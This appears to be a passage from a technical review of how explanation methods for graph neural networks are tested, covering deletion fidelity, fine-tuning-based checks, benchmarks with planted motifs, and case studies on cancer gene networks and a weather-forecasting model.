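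For the normalised line, with the same features as before, they are:

| | Edge IG, message suppression | Edge IG, structural deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Edge a | 0.333 | 0.090 |
| Edge b | 1.174 | −0.833 |
| Sum | 1.507 | −0.743 |

The two columns sum to 2.257 − 0.750 and 2.257 − 3.000, as they should, but edge b ranks first under suppression and last under structural deletion.

GNNExplainer involves the same choice. The version in PyTorch Geometric, a widely used software library, multiplies messages by the learned weights after normalisation, so it is a form of message suppression. A version that applies the weights before normalisation generally produces a different ranking.

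### Testing each ranking both ways

Di Mauro and colleagues checked how often this matters in trained networks, using nine graph-classification datasets (four synthetic and five real) and three architectures (GIN, GCN and GATv2). For each combination of dataset and architecture, they trained networks with two to five layers, using ten random seeds per depth, and explained up to 50 test graphs per network.

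Each version of IG ranked the edges of every graph, giving two rankings per graph. The top 10% to 50% of the edges in each ranking were then removed, once by structural deletion and once by suppression, and the change in the predicted class's score was recorded. The area under the resulting curve is the deletion fidelity, so every graph has four fidelity values, one for each combination of ranking and removal method.

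The GIN networks served as a control, since the theory predicts no difference between the two operations for them. In all nine datasets the operations agreed to within 0.00001, which is rounding error. Of the remaining combinations, 11 were usable. The Tox21 networks gave nearly the same output for every molecule, so fidelity meant little there.

In 10 of those 11 cases, how the two rankings compared in fidelity depended on the operation used to test them. In nine, each ranking scored higher than the other when tested with the operation that had produced it. The table shows five of the 11 cases, including the two that did not follow this pattern.

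| Dataset and network | Lead of the structural ranking, tested by structural deletion | Lead of the suppression ranking, tested by suppression |
|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 |

If the choice of operation made no difference to the comparison, the two leads in each row would sum to zero. On Synth-Dist, a task about the distance between two motifs, the suppression ranking did better on both tests, but its lead was much larger under suppression. On BA-2Motifs, the sum of the leads was −0.263, with a 95% interval from −0.561 to 0.064, so the data do not establish an effect in either direction. That figure is an average, and the sum varied with network depth. It was 0.43 for two-layer networks and −0.92 for four-layer ones.

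A ranking usually does best on the operation that produced it, so a deletion test can favour an explainer because both define removal the same way, even if the explainer's scores are no better for the user's purpose. If a paper reports that one method beats another on a GCN by deletion fidelity, a reader can't tell whether the result would hold under the other operation without knowing which one the test used.

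The same result was weaker for GNNExplainer. Changing only the test, with the ranking held fixed, altered fidelity in seven of the 11 cases, in both directions. Di Mauro and colleagues also built both versions of the explainer, and each scored better under its own operation in only four cases. They treat this part as exploratory because repeated runs on the same graph often produced rankings that were only weakly correlated.

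The verdict also depended on the output measured and the unit of removal. Measuring the predicted probability instead of the class score changed it for two datasets. A GNN treats an undirected edge as two one-way connections, and the main experiment ranked and removed these separately, which can leave one direction of a chemical bond in place. With both directions grouped, each ranking won under its own operation in all 11 cases. Di Mauro and colleagues recommend reporting the operation, the output measured, the class and the unit of removal with every fidelity score.

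The paper does not argue that either operation is the right one. Structural deletion suits a question about the graph, such as what the network would predict if a bond did not exist. Suppression suits a question about the computation, such as how much the network relies on the message that crosses the bond. A large fidelity value shows that the output is sensitive to the chosen operation, not that the explanation is good or that the edge causes anything in the real world. The evidence is also limited as a survey of GNNs because all the tasks are graph classification, the three GATv2 cases all involve molecules, and the datasets are familiar benchmarks rather than a random sample. The team chose the final cases and the main output measure after discarding an earlier run, but before seeing the results reported here.

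### Graphs unlike the training data

Even when the operation is specified, a change in output can be hard to interpret. As with altered photographs, the output may change only because the input is unlike the training data. This problem is worse for graphs because their parts are discrete. A carbon atom can't be dimmed slightly the way a pixel can, and deleting it may leave a chemically impossible molecule.

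Many tests make the change especially large by running the network on the explanation alone. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. The accepted explanation for many of the positive labels is an NO₂ group, which has two bonds. There is no reason to expect a network trained on whole molecules to handle a two-bond fragment sensibly.

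Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, examined how a GIN represents such fragments. Its representations of fragments from toxic molecules were closer to those of non-toxic molecules, and it classified the fragments as non-toxic. A test that keeps only the explanation would therefore mark these fragments as poor explanations. They might be poor, if the network relies on something else. But the network might also rely on exactly those atoms and fail only because the fragments are isolated, and the fidelity score would be the same in both cases.

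Some deliberately bad explanations received high faithfulness scores, which supports this suspicion. In BA-2Motifs, where the correct motif is known, random edge scores had the highest faithfulness of all the methods tested. In a dataset of handwritten digits converted to graphs, the highest faithfulness came from inverting the known answer, so that the least relevant edges had the highest scores.

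Amara and colleagues also compared two removal procedures. The hard version deletes edges and drops nodes, while the soft version keeps every node and sets edge weights to zero. The three best methods differed between the versions on all but one dataset. Some of these networks were GINs. If a GIN's layers add their messages, then by the theorem of Di Mauro and colleagues, deleting an edge has the same effect as setting its weight to zero. The dropped nodes are one likely source of the difference, because a readout over the whole graph no longer includes their features.

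Message suppression keeps the input graph intact, but it can create internal values that never occurred in training. In the averaging example, the surviving message has a third of the strength it would have if it came from an only neighbour. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, applied IG to messages in this way and warned that zero may be an unsuitable baseline for GNNs in general, since it changes the graph's degree statistics. They considered zero acceptable in their synthetic task because the number of neighbours varied between examples, so a network that solved the task already had to handle such changes.

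### Fine-tuning on damaged graphs

GInX-Eval removes the highest-scored 10% of edges from every training and test graph. It then fine-tunes the network on the reduced training graphs, so that the reduced test graphs resemble its training data, and measures its accuracy on those test graphs. It repeats this for 20%, 30% and so on. If accuracy stays low after fine-tuning, the missing edges carried information that the network could not recover from the rest of the graph.

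Amara and colleagues checked the procedure on synthetic graphs where a network had to distinguish house motifs from grids. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell even when they removed irrelevant edges first, so an ordinary deletion test would have rated those edges as important. With fine-tuning, removing irrelevant edges had no effect, while removing the true motif edges caused a sharp drop after the first 10%.

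GInX-Eval requires a round of training for every explainer at every removal level, and Amara and colleagues propose it as an occasional check rather than a routine score. The fine-tuned network also differs from the one the explanation describes. If two groups of edges carry the same information and the original network used only one, removing that group would change the original's output, but fine-tuning could teach the network to use the other. Amara and colleagues note that accuracy can hold steady until the last of a set of correlated edges is removed, then drop suddenly. GInX-Eval therefore measures what the removed edges reveal about the label, which is closer to being true to the data than true to the model.

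Fine-tuning on graphs with the marked edges removed can also leak the label. Suppose an explainer marks ring bonds in toxic molecules and chain bonds in harmless ones. After removal, the toxic molecules have broken rings and the harmless ones have broken chains. The network can learn to predict the label from this difference, so accuracy stays high and the explainer scores badly even though it marked the right bonds. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to ROAR, the method for images on which GInX-Eval builds, and it seems to apply to GInX-Eval for the same reason.

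### Removing only a little

Robust Fidelity, proposed by Zheng and colleagues in 2023, leaves the network unchanged and removes fewer edges from the graph. It deletes each edge in the explanation with a small probability α₁ instead of deleting them all, then runs the network and averages the change in output over many random draws. The companion test, which normally keeps only the explanation, now also keeps each of the other edges with a high probability α₂. Setting α₁ to 1 and α₂ to 0 recovers the ordinary tests. The experiments used α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.9, with 50 draws.

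One test of fidelity scores started from known motifs and made the explanations steadily worse by removing correct edges and adding wrong ones. A good fidelity score should fall as the explanation gets further from the motif, so the rank correlation between score and distance should be −1.

| Network and data | Deleting the whole explanation | Deleting each edge with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
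| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The improvement is large where the ordinary test failed, except in the last row, where both versions ranked the explanations in exactly the wrong order. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this GIN did not generalise well on that task. The comparison also assumes that the networks rely on the known motifs, which is probable for accurate networks on simple synthetic tasks but less certain for molecules.

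Apart from the extra runs, the main drawback is a weaker signal. If an explanation has two edges and each disappears with probability 0.1, 81% of the draws remove nothing. Small removals can also miss redundant edges. Like the ordinary tests, the method ignores the size of the explanation, so by the paper's own account, marking the entire graph trivially gets a perfect score.

F-Fidelity, from largely the same group, combines small removals with fine-tuning. It is meant to handle cases where Robust Fidelity can still go wrong, either because the network is unreliable even after slight damage or because a fixed fraction of a very large explanation is still a lot to remove. F-Fidelity fine-tunes the network once on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fraction β of the whole. During the test it never removes more than that fraction, so the damaged inputs resemble those from fine-tuning.

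The fine-tuning damage is random, so it contains no information about any explainer's choices, which reduces the leakage. One fine-tuned network can also be used to compare all the explainers, which takes much less computation than GInX-Eval. But the test still runs on the fine-tuned network instead of the original.

The main experiments used images, time series and text, so they are only indirect evidence about graphs. Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to an explanation from an established method and checked whether each test ranked the cleaner versions higher. For Grad-CAM explanations on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, the correlation should again have been −1. It was 0.81 for ordinary deletion and 0.99 for retraining with ROAR, so both tended to rank noisier explanations higher. Robust Fidelity scored 0.20 and F-Fidelity −0.60. On a second set of photographs,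 Robust Fidelity and F-Fidelity both scored −1, so fine-tuning is not always needed. Random damage has another drawback on graphs, because the network learns to give stable answers for broken molecules that are still impossible.

### What faithfulness scores can miss

Even when a test removes the right amount in the right way, it may be unclear what a high score establishes. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, treat the common faithfulness scores as versions of one formula that differ in which changes to the graph they allow and how they measure the effect. They prove that, for some networks and graphs, an explanation's score can move across its entire range when only the set of allowed changes differs. In one of their experiments, three GNNs ranked differently on explanation quality depending on whether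 the test could swap in parts of other graphs or only delete edges. The top two were close in both rankings, so this shows instability more than a clear reversal.

They also found that deletion tests can overlook unnecessary edges in an explanation. Consider a one-layer network on the three-node line, with node 3's value as the output. Only edge b, which connects nodes 2 and 3, can affect that output. Ordinary deletion gives the same score to an explanation that marks only b and one that marks both a and b, because node 3 loses all its incoming messages either way. Robust Fidelity has the same problem, since it removes b with the same probability however many other edges the explanation includes.

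To fix this, Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of edges from the explanation. When the test deletes one edge, it always removes b from the shorter explanation but only half the time from the padded one, so the padded one scores lower. They tried this on a GNN that scores its own edges, comparing explanations made of its top 30% and top 90% of edges. Robust Fidelity gave 18 for the 30% explanations and 21 for the 90% ones, while the fixed-number test gave 54 and 34 (higher is better).

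A perfect faithfulness score is not always desirable either. Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the output and every change inside it does. If a GNN gives different neighbourhoods different representations, as GIN was designed to do, the only strictly faithful explanation of a node's classification is everything the network's layers can reach from that node. For a whole-graph prediction, it is the whole graph. These explanations are the same whatever the network has learned, so a useful explanation of such a network has to sacrifice some faithfulness to be selective.

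The most direct test of the scores uses explanations that are known to be wrong. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, study self-explainable GNNs, in which an extractor selects a piece of the graph as the explanation and a classifier makes the prediction from that piece. The extractor can use the piece as a code for the predicted class, so this design does not guarantee that the explanation matters, although it appears to.

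In one example, each graph contains red and blue nodes, and the task is to say whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Each graph also contains one green and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the task. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes itself, then select the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier can then achieve perfect accuracy from the selected node's colour alone, even though the explanation includes none of the red or blue nodes that determine the answer.

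Azzolin and colleagues trained networks to behave this way on four datasets, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. They also found that similar explanations can arise without manipulation. They then measured how often each faithfulness score rejected the planted explanations. The ranges below cover three network designs.

| Test | Coloured nodes | Digits | MUTAG | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
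| Delete the explanation | 15–27% | 38–58% | 4–5% | 9–44% |
| Delete everything else | 12–32% | 65–93% | 21–70% | 8–51% |
| Delete random edges outside the explanation | 0–11% | 99% | 70–75% | 4–14% |
| Swap everything else with another graph's | 0–3% | 99% | 99% | 7–14% |
| EST, the proposed score | 48–49% | 100% | 94–97% | 49–62% |

The swap test detected nearly every false explanation on two datasets and almost none on the coloured nodes, so success on one dataset does not reliably predict success on another. EST, which allows every kind of change outside the explanation instead of just one kind, ranked at or near the top on every dataset. It still missed about half of the false explanations on the coloured nodes and between 38% and 51% on the sentences.

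The trick requires an extractor that can pass a code to the classifier. IG and LRP have no such channel when applied to a finished network, so these results don't show that their scores are similarly uninformative. But the results do weaken the evidence for any explanation justified by a high faithfulness score, since researchers use several of the same tests to evaluate attribution methods.

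## Tests of image attribution methods on graph models

A faithfulness score compares an explanation with a network, but nobody independently knows how the network reasons. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by choosing a task with a known answer, such as detecting a chemical group, and checking whether the attribution scores mark the right atoms. Image attribution methods often do well in these tests, sometimes better than methods designed for graphs.

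### Finding chemical groups

Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues built an early benchmark of this kind in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (2020). In four of their tasks, a network had to tell whether a molecule contained a benzene ring or a particular combination of groups, such as fluoride and carbonyl. Every combination of present and absent groups was equally common, so a network could not succeed by looking for only one group. In a fifth task, the network predicted a measure of solubility that a chemical model calculates by adding up a fixed weight for each type of atom, so the correct score for an atom was its weight in that model. In three further tasks, the network classified nodes by their role in a motif attached to a random graph or a tree.

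The networks were GCNs, GATs, message-passing networks that use edge features, and Graph Nets, which add a state shared by the whole graph. For most comparisons, the researchers trained 195 configurations and kept the most accurate tenth, all of which exceeded 95% accuracy. They compared gradient × input, IG, CAM, two versions of Grad-CAM, the attention weights of GATs, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient × input over noisy copies of the input. On the classification tasks, they measured the area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC), the probability that a random node in the motif scores higher than a random one outside it.

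CAM and IG were the most accurate methods and varied least between configurations, while attention weights did poorly. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues recommended CAM on a GCN, or IG for networks that don't allow CAM. For graphs with no informative node features, they recommended Grad-CAM. This makes sense because IG on node features would attribute the prediction to uninformative inputs, while Grad-CAM scores representations that already contain information about the graph.

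Some details of the design made the tasks easier for these methods. The baseline for IG was a "null graph" with the same bonds as the molecule but an "unspecified" type for every atom and bond. The researchers added null graphs with random labels to the training data so that the network's output at the baseline would be neutral. Most GNNs are not trained this way. If a molecule contained several copies of a group, marking any one of them also counted as correct, even if the method missed the others.

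The tasks also hide CAM's tendency to credit the nodes where messages arrive. Atoms in a benzene ring send many of their messages to each other, so credit that moves from one ring atom to the next stays on the ring and barely changes the accuracy score.

### Accurate explanations and faithful ones

Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, reached a less favourable conclusion using nine real datasets and a measure that doesn't require a known correct explanation. They slightly changed a node's features or rewired a few of its edges, then compared the network's output on the full input with its output on only the parts the explanation marked. Gradient-based methods did poorly by this measure. Randomly chosen edges did about as well as established explainers, and sometimes better. This may be partly because a random selection of edges can preserve the prediction when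 a node's neighbours all carry similar information.

Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2023) used both kinds of test on the same explanations in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*. They built a generator, ShapeGGen, that plants motifs in a large graph and labels each node by the number of motifs in its immediate neighbourhood. Their main graph had 13,150 nodes and used the five-node house as its motif. Each explainer marked the top 25% of nodes. Accuracy was the overlap with the planted motif (the Jaccard index), and unfaithfulness was how much the prediction changed when the network received only the marked parts. These are some of the results for node explanations, using a GIN for the house graph.

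| Method | House graph, overlap (higher is better) | House graph, unfaithfulness (lower is better) | Benzene, overlap | Benzene, unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random nodes | 0.148 | 0.579 | 0.108 | 0.513 |
| Gradient | 0.193 | 0.392 | 0.122 | 0.262 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.222 | 0.452 | 0.291 | 0.551 |
| IG | 0.142 | 0.545 | 0.044 | 0.182 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.102 | 0.534 | 0.129 | 0.444 |
| SubgraphX | 0.324 | 0.254 | 0.371 | 0.513 |

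On the benzene molecules, the overlap and faithfulness measures gave nearly opposite results. IG's explanations overlapped least with the ring, well below random, but were the most faithful. SubgraphX's overlapped most but were no more faithful than random nodes. The network may have relied on atoms outside the ring, or the faithfulness test may have been unreliable because the masked molecules were unlike the training data. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

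IG also overlapped poorly here despite doing well in the 2020 tests, which included a benzene task. The networks differed, and only the earlier ones had learned to give neutral predictions on null graphs. The 2020 tests also measured accuracy with ROC AUC, which uses the whole ranking, while these used the Jaccard index, which uses only the marked quarter. Ordinary IG also had low overlap with planted motifs in the tests of graph-based IG.

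The plain gradient is the only method in the table that beats random nodes in every column, although it did slightly worse than random on both measures for MUTAG. This fits a pattern He, Mishne and colleagues noted in earlier work, where simple saliency maps were consistently a strong baseline and often beat more elaborate methods. They suggest that edge gradients sometimes beat GNNExplainer because GNNExplainer largely discards the size of each edge's effect.

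Scores for individual node features were hardly informative. On the house graph, random features had an unfaithfulness of 0.016, and the best explainer reached 0.015. Agarwal and colleagues also found that explanations were less faithful when the motif was a house instead of a triangle, and when nodes in the correct explanation tended to differ from each other.

### When the planted answer is not the network's answer

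A planted motif explains how the researchers assigned the labels, but it explains the network's prediction only if the network uses the motif. *BAGEL* (2022), another benchmark, cautions that this is not always clear. Agarwal and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Faber and colleagues, list three ways the comparison can fail. Several patterns may each be enough to predict the label, and the network may have learned only one. The network may be a weak predictor that uses something else. Or the correct explanation may be so easy to find that a random or trivial guess recovers it.

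ShapeGGen is meant to avoid these problems, but a generator controls only the data, not how a network uses them. In the house graph, 4 of the 11 node features also correlate with the label. A network could use those features to predict the label without counting all the houses, and an accurate explanation of that network would then overlap little with the houses.

In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) looked for such shortcuts in BA-Shapes, a standard benchmark with 80 houses attached to a random graph of 300 nodes. The network has to classify each node as the top, shoulder or bottom of a house, or as part of no house. The researchers ran a three-layer GCN on different fragments around the shoulder nodes. The roof triangle was enough for the correct prediction, and so was the square below it, with about the same certainty as the whole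 house. An explainer that returned only the square might therefore have described the network correctly, but it would have lost accuracy for omitting the roof. The network had not trained on isolated squares and triangles, which weakens this check.

They also showed that a poor explanation can have a high ROC AUC. Suppose a house has 6 edges, the surrounding graph has 600 others, and an explainer ranks 6 wrong edges first and the house's edges next. A reader who looks at the top six edges sees only wrong ones, but each correct edge still outranks 594 of the 600 others, so the ROC AUC is 0.99. For shoulder nodes, GNNExplainer's average ROC AUC was 0.98, while the area under its precision–recall curve, which depends more on whether the top-ranked edges are correct, was 0.51. The distortion is smaller in small molecules, where the motif contains a larger share of the atoms.

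To cut a ranking down to a short explanation, researchers often keep as many edges as the motif contains, a number nobody knows in a real application. Even with that help, Himmelhuber and colleagues found that the network gave a different prediction on 19% of GNNExplainer's shortened explanations for BA-Shapes, and on 66% of those for nodes at the top of the house motifs.

### Planting a shortcut

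Another kind of test changes what the network learns and checks whether the explanation changes with it. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues labelled molecules by whether they contained one chemical group, then made a second group appear with it increasingly often in the training data. As this correlation grew, the networks became better at detecting the two groups together, although the labels depended only on the first. CAM and IG scores generally marked both groups more accurately as the networks came to rely on the pair.

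*GRAFT* (2026) used a planted node feature in the same way. The researchers added a yes/no feature that was present in 95% of nodes in one class and 5% of the rest, and trained new networks with it. They computed IG scores for ten varied nodes from that class and averaged the scores' absolute values. The planted feature ranked among the top three in all 11 combinations of dataset and architecture, and first in nine. The other two were GCNs on Actor and Squirrel, where node features are less informative.

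On those datasets, the planted feature often also appeared in the profiles of other classes, so the method was better at detecting the shortcut than at showing which class it affected. Still, the result is good evidence that IG can reveal a strong shortcut in the node features. The test covers only those features, which suits a method that keeps the graph fixed.

### A comparison without known answers

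In *Measuring What Matters* (July 2026), Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues evaluated explanations without planted answers. Their ten tasks cover classification and regression on both nodes and edges, using five datasets. They trained two-layer GCNs and GATs and generated about two million explanations with eight methods, scoring node features and edges separately.

The main measure, pertinence, compares removal in the explanation's order, highest score first, with removal in random order. It is the share of steps at which the explanation's order has lowered the output further, averaged over many random orders. A second measure counts the changes needed to alter the prediction, up to 100. The researchers remove edges outright, but they replace a feature with a value from a typical node that received a different prediction, rather than with an artificial zero.

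| Method, node classification | Pertinence, features | Pertinence, edges | Changes needed, features | Changes needed, edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.94 | 0.86 | 25.1 | 38.4 |
| IG | 0.94 | 0.87 | 25.5 | 37.0 |
| LRP | 0.87 | 0.75 | 35.9 | 43.1 |
| Saliency | 0.61 | 0.68 | 50.3 | 42.1 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 32.2 | 42.8 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 82.6 | 61.4 |

Gradient × input and IG led or nearly led on most measures across the tasks. They were nearly identical in quality, but gradient × input took at most 0.03 seconds per explanation and IG took about 0.3 to 1.3 seconds, so Nerini and colleagues recommend gradient × input as the default. GNNExplainer and GraphMask, both designed for graphs, scored close to or below the random level of 0.5 on edges. A score below 0.5 does not prove that a ranking is worse than random, because ties count against the explanation.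 The numbers of edge changes had standard deviations above 20, so the small differences in the last column mean little.

Saliency did much worse than gradient × input, even on edges. This is odd, because each edge in an unweighted graph has weight 1, and multiplying a gradient by 1 changes nothing. The saliency method probably discarded the sign of the gradient, as many versions do, so edges that lowered the output ranked alongside those that raised it. Because versions of saliency differ in this way, good results in one paper may not carry over to another.

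The comparison also leaves out most of the fixes proposed for graphs. It included only open-source methods that could handle all the tasks and score both features and edges. This excluded SubgraphX, PGExplainer and GNN-LRP, which performed best in the 2020 node-flipping tests. The results therefore support gradient × input over GNNExplainer and GraphMask, but they don't show how it compares with walk-based methods. The edge results may also depend on how the test removes an edge, since the networks were GCNs and GATs.

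### Genes in a protein network

*Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues, 2026) compared saliency, IG, LRP and GNNExplainer for cancer research. The first tests used small synthetic graphs of 8 to 12 nodes, in which the label depended on the values of known nodes. This table shows the share of total absolute attribution that fell on those nodes.

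| Location of the signal | IG | LRP | Saliency | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hub and its neighbours | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| A connected group of five nodes | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| A cascade that grows stronger at each step | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

When only one node mattered, saliency always ranked it first, while IG and LRP did so 70% of the time. IG and LRP were much better when the signal was spread over several nodes, but the way the researchers created the signal probably helped them. The hub's neighbours, for example, had values around 2 or −2, while background noise had a standard deviation of 0.3. IG and LRP both multiply by a node's value in some form, so they favour nodes with large values even before the network's weights are taken into account. Ranking nodes by the size of their values would show how much of the advantage comes from this.

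The real data were gene-activity measurements from 1,222 breast cancer samples, placed on a network of associations between proteins. The classifier had a balanced accuracy of 89.7%. Higgins and colleagues examined attribution around four well-known cancer genes: TP53, BRCA1, ESR1 and MYC. IG scores were the most concentrated near these genes, at 4.4 to 11.2 times the background level, compared with about 2 times for saliency and less than 0.3 times for GNNExplainer. But when they ranked all genes by score, IG had an AUC of about 0.3 for picking out the genes in these neighbourhoods, below the 0.5 expected by chance, while saliency had an AUC of about 0.6. Apparently a few neighbours had very high IG scores while most ranked low.

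IG gave the four cancer genes themselves a score of zero. Attribution peaked among their direct neighbours and faded with distance, and LRP showed a similar but weaker pattern. The paper interprets this as a sign that disease signals are spread over a hub's neighbourhood. Another possible reason is that the IG and LRP formulas give a node a score of zero if its own feature is zero. Saliency, which does not multiply by the feature, gave TP53 and ESR1 clearly non-zero scores. The pattern could therefore come partly from these genes' input values, and comparing those values with the scores would test this.

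Higgins and colleagues used the pattern to build a score for finding other hubs. With IG, the score correlated strongly with a gene's number of connections (rank correlation 0.72). This correlation may reflect real influence, because a well-connected gene can affect more nodes in a network that sums messages. Combining the rankings from IG, saliency and LRP moved BRCA1 from rank 900 to 149 and TP53 into the top five, but ESR1 and MYC dropped. They tested the score on the same four genes that had inspired it, so its performance on other disease genes remains unknown.

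### Explaining a weather forecast

*GNN-VIEW*, a browser tool from ETH Zürich released in October 2026, applies IG to a much larger model based on the design of GraphCast, a weather-forecasting GNN. The model's input is the state of the atmosphere at two times, six hours apart, on a grid with points every 1.5 degrees. This input has 166 fields, each containing one variable at one of the two times, for a total of about 4.8 million numbers. The model maps the input to a coarser mesh, passes messages across the mesh, and maps the results back to the grid as a forecast for six hours later.

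The user picks one forecast value, and the tool scores every input number. The baseline is the long-term average of each field, so the scores should add up to the difference between the chosen forecast value and the model's output for an average atmosphere.

#### Hurricane Laura

The worked example is the forecast for 12:00 UTC on 27 August 2020, six hours after Hurricane Laura reached land, at a grid point at 31.5° N, 93° W. The model accurately predicted the temperature there at a pressure of 925 hPa, fairly close to the ground. Most of the attribution went to the 925 hPa temperature field from six hours earlier and formed a compact patch around the grid point.

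The forecast of six-hour rainfall was poor, and its attribution was very different, with no field dominating. The highest-ranked fields were temperature and geopotential (a measure of the height of pressure levels) at higher altitudes, which describe the storm's surroundings more than the storm itself. Moisture and wind, known physical causes of rain, contributed little, and earlier rainfall was not in the top ten. The tool's developers hypothesize that at this coarse resolution, the model predicts rain from large-scale circulation patterns instead of the relevant physical processes.

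One reason for caution is that the fields are correlated. If temperature and geopotential carry information about moisture, the network can learn to use them instead, just as the networks trained on correlated sea-temperature maps could rely on any of several neighbouring cells. A low score for moisture shows that the network made little use of that field, but the forecast may still be related to moisture.

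#### Checking the scores

The developers measured how much of the change in output the scores recovered with different numbers of integration steps. They used 50 random targets and 50 with large model errors, with no more than ten from any one family of variables. On the high-error targets, the median recovery was 96% with only 4 steps, the tool's default. Some targets still had gaps above 5%, so the developers recommend 8 steps on faster hardware. In the hurricane example, 4 steps recovered 99.42% of the change for temperature and 98.8% for rainfall, while 64 steps recovered 99.99%. The maps looked almost the same at 4 and 64 steps, so integration error does not explain the unusual rainfall map.

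They also replaced all the model's weights with random ones five times and recomputed the scores each time. Researchers introduced this check for image methods, some of which behave much like edge detectors whatever the network has learned. Here, maps from the trained model correlated less with maps from the random models than the random models' maps did with each other. The maps' spatial patterns also had almost no correlation with the input fields. The maps therefore reflect what the model learned rather than just the weather in the input. Gradient × input passed the check about as well as IG.

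For the deletion tests, the developers replaced the highest-scored inputs with their training average and measured how much the forecast changed. They compared this with removing inputs at random and with removing inputs from the fields with the largest values first. The second control would also be useful in the cancer study. They never removed the target variable's previous value at the target point, because the model copies it directly to the output and any method that ranked it first would have looked faithful. IG identified influential fields better than ranking them by size did, both in the hurricane example and across the two sets of 50 targets. But IG probably has some advantage, because it and the test both use average weather to represent a missing input.

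#### The mesh between the inputs

Together, these checks are good evidence that the maps show which input fields and regions moved the forecast away from the forecast for average weather. Scoring only the inputs suits a weather model because its graph, like the grid of an image, is the same for every input.

The edges still determine how information travels, but the maps do not show this. The scores cover only values on the input grid, not the mesh nodes that relay information between regions, so the rainfall map can mark a distant region as influential without showing how its influence reached Louisiana. A score of zero could mean either that the model has learned to ignore a grid point or that the point has no connection through which it could affect the forecast.

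*GNN-VIEW* found disconnected points and other faults in the graph of an ocean model called Njord. Data from some grid points in the Kara Sea never entered the model, a mesh edge crossed Wales, and isolated mesh nodes near Denmark cut the Baltic Sea off from the rest of the ocean. The tool found these faults by filtering nodes and edges by their number of connections and their length, without using attribution. *GNN-VIEW* leaves explanation methods that account for graph structure to future work.

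### Why a flawed score can rank well

On the three-node line 1–2–3 with features 4, 1 and 0, gradient × input gives scores of 4, 2 and 0. Suppose a benchmark counts nodes 1 and 2 as the correct explanation. Both outrank node 3, so the ROC AUC is 1, the maximum. But node 2 scores 2, while deleting it lowers the output by 6. The ROC AUC doesn't reflect this error because it only compares the ranks of nodes inside the explanation with those of nodes outside it.

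If node 2's feature were 0, the scores would be 4, 0 and 0. Node 2 would tie with the irrelevant node 3, and the ROC AUC would fall to 0.75, even though every message from node 1 would still go through node 2. Most benchmarks contain few cases like this. In the molecules of Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues, every atom has a type, so its feature is non-zero, and an atom that relays messages within a motif usually also contributes through its own feature. In the two-layer networks of Nerini and colleagues, a message passes through at most one intermediate node.

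The results change when the correct answer is a route. In the simulated epidemics described earlier, searching for the strongest walks worked clearly better than joining the edges with the highest IG scores.
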